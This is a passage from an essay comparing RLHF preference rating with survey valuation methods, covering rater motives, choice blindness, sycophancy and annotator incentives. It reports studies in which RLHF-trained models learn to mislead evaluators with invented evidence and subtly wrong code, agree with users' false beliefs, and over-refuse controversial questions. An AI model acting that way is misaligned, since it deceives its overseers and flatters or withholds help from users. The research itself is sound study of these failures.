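Raters favor the better reply either way, but when they respond weakly to errors, another trait can more easily determine which reply they prefer. Suppose the reply with five errors is also longer and gets the undeserved bonus of 0.8 from the earlier example. Raters who count errors fully would still choose the more accurate reply 60% of the time, but raters who judge by a typical image would choose it only 35% of the time, and the reward model would learn from their choices to rank the reply with five errors higher.

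The number of errors isn't always what matters. A wrong dose of a heart drug is worse than five misspelled names, so a rater who reacts only to the most serious error would be right in that case. A fair test needs errors that are about equally harmful, as the bird study compared different numbers of the same kinds of bird.

### The trained model as a shared good

A single reply is a private good for most purposes. If a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord, she can use the letter, but it does little for anyone else. But developers combine many ratings to train a model that millions of people may use, and one person's use doesn't make the model worse for the others.

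The company can still exclude people by charging for access or not offering the product in their country, which makes the model what economists call a club good. Among the model's users, however, its behavior is close to a public good. If training makes it add a warning to every medical answer, nurses will get the warning as well as worried parents. Personal settings can weaken this effect, but users still start from the same defaults.

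A rating therefore resembles a vote on a common policy, even though each rater sees only one prompt at a time. Raters may answer differently when they realize this. Suppose 100 raters compare two versions of a reply about painkillers, one with a warning and one without. For their own use, 70 would prefer the version without the warning, but 60 think the chatbot should give everyone the warning. The version without it would get 70% of the votes if raters thought of themselves and 40% if they thought of all users. Raters would be answering honestly in both cases, but the first result would train the model to leave the warning out and the second would train it to include the warning.

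Warm glow depends on what the rater has in mind, not on what the developer later does with her answer. A user who clicks thumbs-down because a recipe left out the oven temperature is probably thinking about the meal she is making. An Arena visitor may be thinking about the prompt she just typed, or about helping to rank the models. An annotator who has read a long guideline about protecting vulnerable users is more likely to feel that she is contributing to a larger cause. She could also answer strategically if she comes to see her choice as a vote.

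### On whose behalf raters judge

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. A rater might extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Evidence can concern facts or what a community believes, and these call for different raters. The last column of the table adds the closest equivalent in survey research.

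| Role | Question the rater answers | Closest equivalent in survey research |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which output would the designers choose? | An assistant sorting interview answers by the researcher's rules |
| Evidence about facts | Which output is correct? | A panel of experts |
| Evidence about a community | Which output would people here find acceptable? | An opinion poll |
| Authority | Which output should the system give? | A binding vote on a public program |

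Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model trained on human ratings. Its developers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and preferred applicants whose judgments agreed with their own.

Under extension, a rater applies the guidelines instead of stating her own preference. She may love long, friendly letters and still choose the short one because the guidelines favor brevity. Survey researchers worry about respondents who give the answer they think the interviewer would like, but the developer pays raters to do just that. The developer can also check a sample of her choices against the designers' own, whereas economists have no correct answers for what a clean coast is worth to a respondent. The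 record of valuation surveys therefore has little bearing on this kind of rating, except where the guidelines don't cover a case and the rater relies on her own taste.

When raters provide evidence, their accuracy matters more than their wishes. Coyne recommends using raters this way for questions that require relevant knowledge, such as whether a drug dose is correct. For offensiveness, he recommends asking about community standards, so raters should be representative of the community or understand its views. A survey's wording can still bias their answers, but unlike respondents in contingent valuation, they aren't trading money for a good.

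Giving raters authority comes closest to a survey about a public good. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. Respondents to the Alaska survey made a similar kind of decision when they voted on a program that either everyone or no one would get. Raters with authority can show the same failures as survey respondents, including warm glow, because they are deciding what would be good for other people.

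Few raters may have this authority. Coyne argues that they would have to be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developers would have to agree to be bound by their choices. Annotators hired by a vendor and selected for agreeing with the developer don't meet these conditions. Coyne's examples of the authority model are research proposals, including one that lets a developer choose which groups decide what counts as a toxic comment, and in what proportions.

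Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, her own standards or those of her community. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree, but he doesn't test the idea. A developer could test it by giving three groups the same pairs of outputs and asking one group which output fits company policy, another which output most people would find acceptable, and the third which output the chatbot should give everyone. If the groups' answers hardly differ, the distinction matters less in practice than in theory.

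### Moral display on safety and political questions

Warm glow seems most likely to return when a comparison has an obvious moral side. Suppose someone asks how much alcohol is safe with a common painkiller. One reply gives the limits, and the other declines to answer and recommends seeing a doctor. A rater may choose the refusal because choosing it makes her feel responsible, even if she would have wanted the limits herself.

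Economists have proposed a similar mechanism for stated payments. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* explains much of the variation in hypothetical bias with a model in which people enjoy seeing themselves as morally good. A generous answer to a hypothetical question gives them that satisfaction without the expense of a real donation. A rater likewise loses nothing by choosing a cautious reply, although the person who needed the information is worse off.

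Even choices with real consequences can be misleading when the act of choosing causes guilt or pride. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found that people's choices measured their well-being inaccurately, both in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about important economic decisions. A rater might likewise feel guilty about choosing a frank reply that she believes would help the user.

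In its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, Anthropic reported that its previous chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions, and traced this to raters who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This is some evidence of moral display in ratings, but there are other explanations. One is that the raters had to pick the more harmful of two replies, and a refusal rarely looks like the more harmful one.

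A stronger test would vary how dangerous the request is. If raters weigh the harm, many more should choose the refusal when a user asks about making a poison than when a user asks about mixing alcohol with a painkiller. If raters mainly want to be on the side of safety, the shares choosing refusal should be closer. Judgment by a typical image could also bring the shares closer, so researchers would also need to ask some raters which reply they would want for themselves and others which reply everyone should get. Moral display should be stronger when the question is about everyone, although concern for other users could have the same effect.

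Coyne recommends the authority model for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot gives it. One objection is that raters might vote to show loyalty to their side, and a majority could then train the chatbot to withhold a fact.

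When raters choose replies to display their politics, the effects can at least partly cancel out if similar numbers of raters come from each side, because the two sides favor opposite replies. Developers can't expect the same balance on safety questions, since people of all political views may feel that they are acting responsibly when they choose the cautious reply. This error is linked to a feature of the replies, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

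## Outputs that raters can inspect

Respondents to the Alaska survey voted on escort ships that did not yet exist, to protect a coast that most of them had never seen. A rater who compares two letters to a landlord can read every word of both. The argument that raters should therefore give better answers has three premises:

1. Survey respondents judge a future change from a description, and the good is often unfamiliar to them.
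2. Raters have the thing they are judging in front of them.
3. People who can inspect a thing know what it is and can form an opinion of it.

If all three are true, raters should rarely be unsure what they are judging or give non-attitudes, which are answers that don't reflect an actual opinion.

The premise about surveys is mostly right, although some surveys ask about familiar products. Descriptions leave out details, and respondents supply their own. In trials of the bird questionnaire, for example, some people worried about children falling into the ponds. The premises about raters are less certain.

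### Whether familiarity steadies answers

Economists have some evidence that familiarity with a good makes people's answers steadier. Tuncel and Hammitt found a smaller gap between WTA and WTP among experienced people, and John List reported in 2003 that experienced traders at sports-card shows hardly displayed the endowment effect, while ordinary visitors did. But the experienced people had practice in valuing or trading as well as knowledge of the good, so it is hard to say which made their answers steadier.

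Psychologists have studied how firmly people hold their answers by secretly changing those answers. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then showed them the rejected face as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure called choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political views, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

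*Aligning to Illusions* describes a similar experiment with AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that called it their choice. Participants remarked on only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

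People seem to hold more firmly to moral views, which they had before the experiment, than to judgments of unfamiliar faces or AI replies. This fits the idea that familiarity makes judgments firmer, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Participants could no longer see the reply they had picked, so some may have forgotten it. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

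The paper goes too far in treating an unnoticed swap as a corrupted training label. Ordinary rating interfaces don't swap choices, so they would have recorded each participant's original choice. The experiment is better evidence that people aren't firmly committed to their reasons than that they choose badly.

### What a rater can tell by reading

Economists classify the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which she learns about by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which she may be unable to judge even after using it, such as whether her car needed the repair a mechanic recommended.

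| Quality | When a buyer can judge it | Example in an AI output | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Before use | Tone, layout, length | Anyone who reads the output |
| Experience | During use | Whether a program runs | A user afterwards, or an annotator who tries it |
| Credence | Perhaps never | Whether medical or legal advice was sound | Sometimes an expert |

The letter to the landlord has qualities of all three kinds. A rater can recognize its tone at once. The tenant has to send it to learn whether it works. She may never learn whether it cited the strongest rule in her favor, because the landlord might repair the boiler even if it didn't.

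Even when raters can read the output, their ratings therefore give a developer only part of the information the developer wants. An annotator never sends the letter. The tenant might send it, but if she clicks thumbs-up as soon as she has read it, she is rating it on her first impression.

When raters can't judge one quality, they have to choose based on the others. Suppose two replies give the dose of a drug. One has a warmer tone, which adds 0.4 to its score on the reward model's scale, and the other has the correct dose, which adds 1.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 69% of raters who recognize the wrong dose would choose the correct reply, compared with 40% of those who can judge only the tone. If a quarter of raters recognize the wrong dose, the correct reply gets 47% of the votes. It wins a majority only if more than a third of raters recognize the wrong dose.

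### Training outputs for approval

The Alaska team used the same description of the oil spill in every interview. Developers, however, train a chatbot to produce outputs that raters approve of, so mistakes that raters tend to miss can become more common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two small language models. One produced answers to questions about long passages, with supporting arguments, and the other produced programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

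The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model based either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Arena. For programming, it had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

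| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the task and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than training in general, seems to have caused the problem.

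The programming result is the most troubling for the argument that raters can judge outputs by inspecting them, because evaluators could run the programs and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. But its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written. In one comparison, the trained model misled evaluators in this way despite passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model passed 58.3% and its errors were easier to catch.

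On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with statistics it invented or quotations it picked from the passage. The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was more likely to contradict itself, and evaluators noticed the contradictions.

These models were much weaker than the chatbots of 2026, so the percentages in the table are mainly of historical interest. Evaluators also worked under time limits and judged one output at a time. Seeing a correct program beside a wrong one might have helped them notice the error. But the cause doesn't depend on weak models, and a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

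Contingent valuation has no real equivalent of this problem. A polluted coast doesn't change to suit whatever respondents overlook.

### Agreement with the user

Survey respondents may flatter the interviewer, but when people rate AI outputs, the output itself may contain flattery. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A rater can easily see that the reply agrees with the user, but may need to check other sources to find out whether the user was right.

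Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a taste for agreement can pass from raters to a chatbot. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and pairs of replies in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing reply, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of

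ln(P / (1 − P))

Averaging this quantity over all such pairs shows whether the reward model will score agreement higher than correction. The average can differ from the overall vote. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections. They choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine of the corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing reply gets 54% of the votes, but its average score advantage is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher on average.

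Optimization then makes the replies that the reward model favors more common. In the standard theory of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how hard the developer optimizes, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies agree with the user's mistake, and these score 0.5 higher than the corrections. Training raises their share from 50% to 62% with β = 1, and to 73% with β = 2. If only 5% of replies agreed at the start, β = 1 would raise the share to 8%, so the same bias in the reward model has less effect on a chatbot that nearly always corrects the user.

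Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show that raters caused the bias, since reward models can make mistakes that raters didn't.

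The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. If they are right, product users and Arena visitors would reward agreement more than annotators who judge other people's prompts do.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, fits this idea. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to the model within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

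Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The testers had read the outputs and noticed something that the scores and the users' choices did not reveal. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

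Developers could counter the bias by subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the share of agreeing replies at 50%. But someone first has to know that the belief is false, and raters often can't tell.

Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human feedback with written rules or judgments by other AI models. But AI judges have a similar weakness. In another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, AI models chose between two replies, and a user then called the rejected reply much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Nobody normally argues with an AI judge during training, so this failure may matter less there than in conversation.

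### Beliefs about the system

Raters may also think about the system that produced an output and what it is likely to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If the car sometimes swerves, a sensible rater would prefer the inland road, even when videos of both trips show the car arriving safely.

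The team tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. All the videos showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe trip (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If no averages were tied, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have been more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the safe-trip group about 66% of the time.

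Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because others failed the attention and confidence checks. It included only the answers in which people reported extreme confidence. The instructions stressed that the answers would improve the car, which probably made people think more about its future driving than a typical rating task would.

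A rater of text might reason the same way. If she believes a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong, she may choose a reply that refers the user to a pharmacist over one that states a dose, even when the stated dose is correct. She is then judging the chatbot's future behavior, which she can't inspect, and this puts her closer to the position of a survey respondent.

Such a belief isn't necessarily a source of error. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with dangerous cliffs, and trained it using labels based on different assumptions about how often it moved at random. When half of its moves were random, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on perfect control. When none were random, labels based on the correct rate led to 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on a 50% rate. But when 10% were random,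 labels based on perfect control did better than those based on the correct rate, 3.11 to 1.47.

The paper recommends showing raters representative samples of the system's current behavior before they judge it. Developers can still hide which model wrote each output by showing the samples separately from the comparisons.

### Different scores for the same content

A rater may have no opinion of an output even when nothing about it is hidden. Political surveys have the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The researchers looked for similar behavior in two datasets of people's scores from 0 to 100.

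In the first dataset, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. The researchers examined 683 pairs of scores, each pair given by the same person to replies to near-identical prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. But the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so in the other 71, people may have had good reason to give different scores.

In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, described in an appendix to the paper, scores differed by at least 15 points in 54–55% of pairs, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If people were scoring the same content, identical prompts should have produced closer scores. The differences therefore seem to come mainly from the replies or from random variation, and the figures can't separate the two.

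The researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct explanation of whether people may bury a geocache at 89 one time and 15 another. A third scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

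Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting and the geocache. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, because a reply such as the one about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive depending on what a rater has in mind. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

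These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also inferred what raters were thinking from the content. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes largely because they could not imagine a stable preference about them.

Still, the greeting is a counterexample to the premise that people can form an opinion of anything they can inspect. The rater could see everything there was to judge. She may not have cared about it, but she had to give a number on the scale anyway.

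In a pairwise comparison, a rater's indifference would do little harm. If raters choose at random between two equally good greetings, each wins about half the time, and the reward model correctly learns to score them about equally. But on a scale from 0 to 100, an indifferent rater can give a good greeting a score of 10.

Constructed preferences can distort ratings more, because the raters' errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose raters compare a neutral answer about Kanye West with an opinionated one. Many may choose the neutral answer if the instructions mention balance, or the opinionated one if they mention directness.

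When contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses the neutral answer in 75% of them has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. They object when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the answers appear.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, tests sensitivity to wording, although its raters scored how harmful a user's prompt was and saw no AI output. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Of 281 pairs of scores, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

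| What both prompts asked for | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Ways to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Ways to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor prompts produced about the same share of large differences. For the app prompts, the raters' changes mostly canceled out, leaving the averages about 1 point apart. This looks like random error that more raters would reduce. For the reactor prompts, the change in wording lowered the average by 15 points, and one rater went from 100 to 0, which looks like an effect of wording that more raters would confirm.

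But the reactor prompts may not have been fully equivalent. One asked for a rapid increase in reactivity "ignoring alarms". The other asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a layperson could mistake for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Scores for the question about the executives' education varied least, perhaps because people understood it easily, but scores so close to zero also had little room to differ.

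On four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful. Raters scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other in only 7.9% of cases. Many gave the two prompts similar scores, so this result doesn't show which one they would have chosen in a direct comparison. But the low rate of large reversals fits the researchers' view that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

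There is less evidence from actual comparisons. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If participants and the original raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each group picked the better reply about 67% of the time, because 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. But some pairs may have had no better reply, so part of the disagreement may have been a difference in taste.

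Developers could tell differing tastes from non-attitudes by showing raters the same pairs a few weeks later with the sides swapped. Raters with different tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while raters with no opinion would reverse about half of theirs.

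## Low stakes and the incentive to answer carefully

People in the Alaska survey had some reason to think that their votes mattered, because the government might have charged the tax and paid for the escort ships. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, call a question consequential if the respondent believes that her answer may influence an outcome she cares about. Economists should read her answer to such a question as an attempt to influence the outcome, which may or may not involve telling the truth. If the question isn't consequential, every answer is equally good for her, and economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say.

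A yes/no vote on a tax is the simplest case. Let U₁ be how well off a voter is with the program and its tax, and U₀ how well off she is without them. Voting yes instead of no changes her expected well-being by

(p(yes) − p(no)) × (U₁ − U₀)

where p(yes) and p(no) are the chances that the program goes ahead after each vote. If a yes raises that chance at all, she does best by voting yes when she wants the program and no when she doesn't. If her vote has no effect, the whole expression is zero whatever she wants.

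The result depends on three conditions: everyone has to pay if the program goes ahead, more yes votes make the program more likely to go ahead, and the vote doesn't affect anything else the voter cares about.

Answering honestly is then a respondent's best choice however small her influence, but she may gain very little from it. Suppose the program is worth $45 to her and would cost her $30. If her vote raises the program's chance of adoption by one in 10,000, voting correctly is worth 0.15 cents to her. That is enough reason to vote yes if she already knows she wants the program, but not to spend five minutes working out whether she does.

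### Small chances and small rewards

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested the theory at a sports-card show in Tucson. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the group should pay $10 for a ticket stub from a famous baseball game. For some groups, the majority decision was final. For others, a die roll decided whether the vote would count, and the rest knew that no money would change hands. Craig Landry and John List ran a similar experiment with football stubs. Poe and Vossler (2012) bring the results together in *Consequentiality and contingent values*.

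| Stub and price | Share voting yes when the vote certainly counts | 80% chance that it counts | 50% chance | 20% chance | Purely hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, $5 | 33% | | 32% | | 84% |
| Football, $10 | 19% | | 20% | | 75% |
| Baseball, $10 | 46% | 41% | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Support hardly depended on the chance that the vote would count, as long as that chance was above zero. But the samples were small, and in the baseball experiment the 2-point difference in support between a vote that was certain to count and one with a 20% chance of counting has a margin of error of about 17 points. A 20% chance is also far larger than the influence of a single respondent in a national survey, let alone that of a single rater.

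In other experiments, researchers told each person how much money she would receive if a vote passed and how much she would pay, so they knew which vote was in her interest. In the four studies that Poe and Vossler combine, 92% of 603 votes were in the voter's interest. Most of the mistakes came when the two amounts were close, and one of the studies suggests that people may not have cared about gains and losses of less than a dollar. Carson, Groves and colleagues also allow that people may put in less effort, and so answer more randomly, when their votes are less likely to count.

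### The objection to "hypothetical bias"

Carson and Groves think economists have misread much of the evidence that people overstate what they would pay. Many experiments compare a real payment with the answer to a question that clearly can't affect anything. They consider these experiments "completely useless" for judging surveys that may influence policy.

Comparing survey answers with real donations may not show how wrong the survey answers are. Suppose restoring a wetland is worth $40 to someone. In a survey she may say she would give $60, because strong support could persuade a charity to start a campaign. When the campaign begins, she may give only $10 and let other donors pay for the rest, which economists call free-riding. Her survey answer overstates the wetland's value to her by $20 and her donation understates it by $30, so the $50 gap between them doesn't measure either error.

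The theory also explains two findings about consumer goods that seem to conflict. People tend to overstate their interest in a new product, which may help bring it to market. When the product already exists, they appear more sensitive to price than actual shoppers, which may help lower its price.

This defense makes the theory hard to refute with the usual experiments, since the theory predicts nothing when a question is inconsequential and predicts a gap between hypothetical and real answers when people can donate. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, compared real and hypothetical votes in several countries and found that people in Niger understated what they would pay. That fits a theory that doesn't predict the gap's direction, but it would also fit a difference in manners between countries. A better test is a survey that meets the theory's conditions,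 followed by a real vote on the same proposal.

*Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compares a survey about a public water supply with the binding vote that followed. The village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, surveyed its residents before deciding whether to hold a referendum. At a cost of $250 a quarter per household, 48% of respondents were in favor, compared with 46% in the binding vote. The match is close, but it comes from one village and one price, and residents probably understood a water supply better than most people understand a distant coast.

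### The tree-planting experiment

In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) tested the theory by randomly assigning 220 volunteers in Quebec City to four groups. Each volunteer voted on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at personal costs of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars.

Three groups could end up paying for real trees. In the first, a die roll picked one project, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. In the second, each vote added a poker chip to a bag, and one draw decided the outcome. The third group knew only that its votes would help determine which project went ahead. The fourth group paid nothing, but the researchers told everyone in the experiment that policymakers would see the results.

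The three paying groups placed statistically indistinguishable values on the projects, while the fourth group stated higher values. Its average for one mid-sized project was $59.63, 32% higher than the first group's $45.05. When asked how far they thought the authorities would take their choices into account, 25 of the 55 people in the fourth group answered "weakly" or less. With those 25 people excluded, the group's values no longer differed significantly from those of people who paid.

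Dropping 25 people also makes any difference harder to detect, so this last result is weaker evidence than it looks. But Vossler and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept everyone in the analysis and let the stated values vary with the strength of belief.

### Doubts about belief in consequences

Critics object that a survey method is weak if it depends on respondents believing that their answers will have consequences. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, point out that survey scripts can fail to create this belief, that many of the policies in surveys are still hypothetical, and that nobody can measure the belief objectively. Researchers have to ask people whether they hold it, usually after the main question. Someone who wants a policy may say her answer will matter because she hopes it will.

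*Measuring consequentiality* (Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 737 people in the Appalachian region about a tax to reduce polluted runoff from roads. Those who doubted that the survey would have consequences were willing to pay an amount not significantly different from zero. In Quebec, by contrast, the doubters had stated a higher willingness to pay than everyone else. Some doubters may say yes because they don't expect to be billed, while others may say no because they don't expect the program to happen, so a researcher can't correct for disbelief by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

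### Why two options do not guarantee honest ratings

A pairwise comparison offers two options, like the vote on a tax, but it fails the third condition for honesty to be the best policy, which is that a vote must affect nothing else the voter cares about. A rater's choice between two replies can change how the chatbot answers other prompts or where its developer stands in a ranking. A rater who finds the blunter of two replies better may still choose the gentler one because she thinks the chatbot is too blunt in general.

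People respond to such links. In another part of the Tucson experiment, the researchers gave some groups a second way to get the baseball stub that depended on how they voted. Carson and Groves report that this changed people's votes on the original offer.

Raters seldom know exactly how developers will use their choices, which may keep most of them from answering strategically. In the Quebec study, only one of the 55 people in the unpaid group said that other people's likely votes had influenced her own, compared with 13 of the 52 in the group that paid under an unknown rule. In the second group, the uncertainty mainly made answers more variable and did not significantly change the average. The strategic failures described below are therefore more likely to come from a few motivated raters than from everyone.

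### Paid annotators and minimal effort

An annotator's label is one of perhaps 100,000, and she may never use the chatbot it helps to train. In Carson and Groves's terms, the rating question is nearly inconsequential for her, apart from its effect on her pay and job security. Theory therefore predicts that she will do as little work as she can without getting caught.

Suppose a rater's time is worth $15 an hour, and reading carefully takes her 2.5 minutes longer per comparison than skimming. Reading carefully then costs her an extra 62.5 cents per comparison. Assume it raises her chance of choosing correctly from 65% to 85%, and her employer checks 5% of her choices against known answers. Her chance of failing a check falls by 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point, so reading carefully pays only if a failed check costs her more than $62.50, about four hours' wages. If the employer checked 20%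 of her choices, the threshold would fall to about $16.

Losing future work could easily cost an annotator more than these sums, but that threat encourages care only on comparisons with a known answer. An employer can check whether she noticed a wrong drug dose much more easily than whether she thought about which of two condolence messages was kinder.

Skimming does more damage than random clicking, because a skimmer may favor whichever reply looks longer and better organized, and that error is feature-linked.

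Higher wages alone may not make raters more careful. *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that online workers did more tasks when paid more but did not do them better. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for quality improved proofreading, where extra effort finds more errors. For AI ratings, this suggests that bonuses should work best for fact-checking and worst for matters of taste.

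*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the relationship between a company and its preference annotators and concludes that a bonus scheme needs a good system for assessing quality. Such a system is difficult to build because two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

Annotators can now also save effort by having a chatbot do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on a summarizing task had used a language model. The study was small, and workers are more tempted to hand over writing a summary than picking one of two replies. But if annotators also use chatbots to compare replies, some of the human preferences developers pay for will actually come from a model.

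### Pay for agreement

When no correct answer exists, an employer may reward annotators for agreeing with each other. Suppose an annotator earns a bonus of 10 cents if her choice matches that of another annotator picked at random. She prefers the blunt reply to a political question but expects 70% of the others to choose the cautious one.

| Her answer | Chance of a match | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
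| Blunt, her own view | 30% | 3 cents |
| Cautious, the expected majority view | 70% | 7 cents |

She more than doubles her expected bonus by hiding her opinion. If her own reaction had led her to expect that 55% of the others would prefer the blunt reply, honesty would have earned her 5.5 cents on average and dishonesty 4.5. When raters are paid for agreement, honesty pays better only for those who think most of the others share their opinion.

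If two thirds of the minority switch to the cautious reply, its share rises from 70% to 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in score rises from 0.85 to 2.20, so the reward model learns that a contested preference is almost unanimous. The ranking can also reverse. Suppose 60% of annotators privately prefer the blunt reply, but all of them expect the others to choose the cautious one. If they all vote for the reply they expect to earn them money, the cautious reply wins every vote, which confirms their expectation.

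Annotators can also try to guess what the employer's checkers want. This suits a developer who hired them to apply its guidelines, but a developer who hopes to learn what people in general prefer will instead get the annotators' guesses about what the developer wants.

Rewarding agreement can still be useful when a question has a right answer. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested many incentives on workers describing the content of websites. Workers were more accurate when a financial incentive was tied to thinking about other people's answers, while most other incentives had little effect. A worker who expects everyone to see the same facts can predict their answers by looking carefully.

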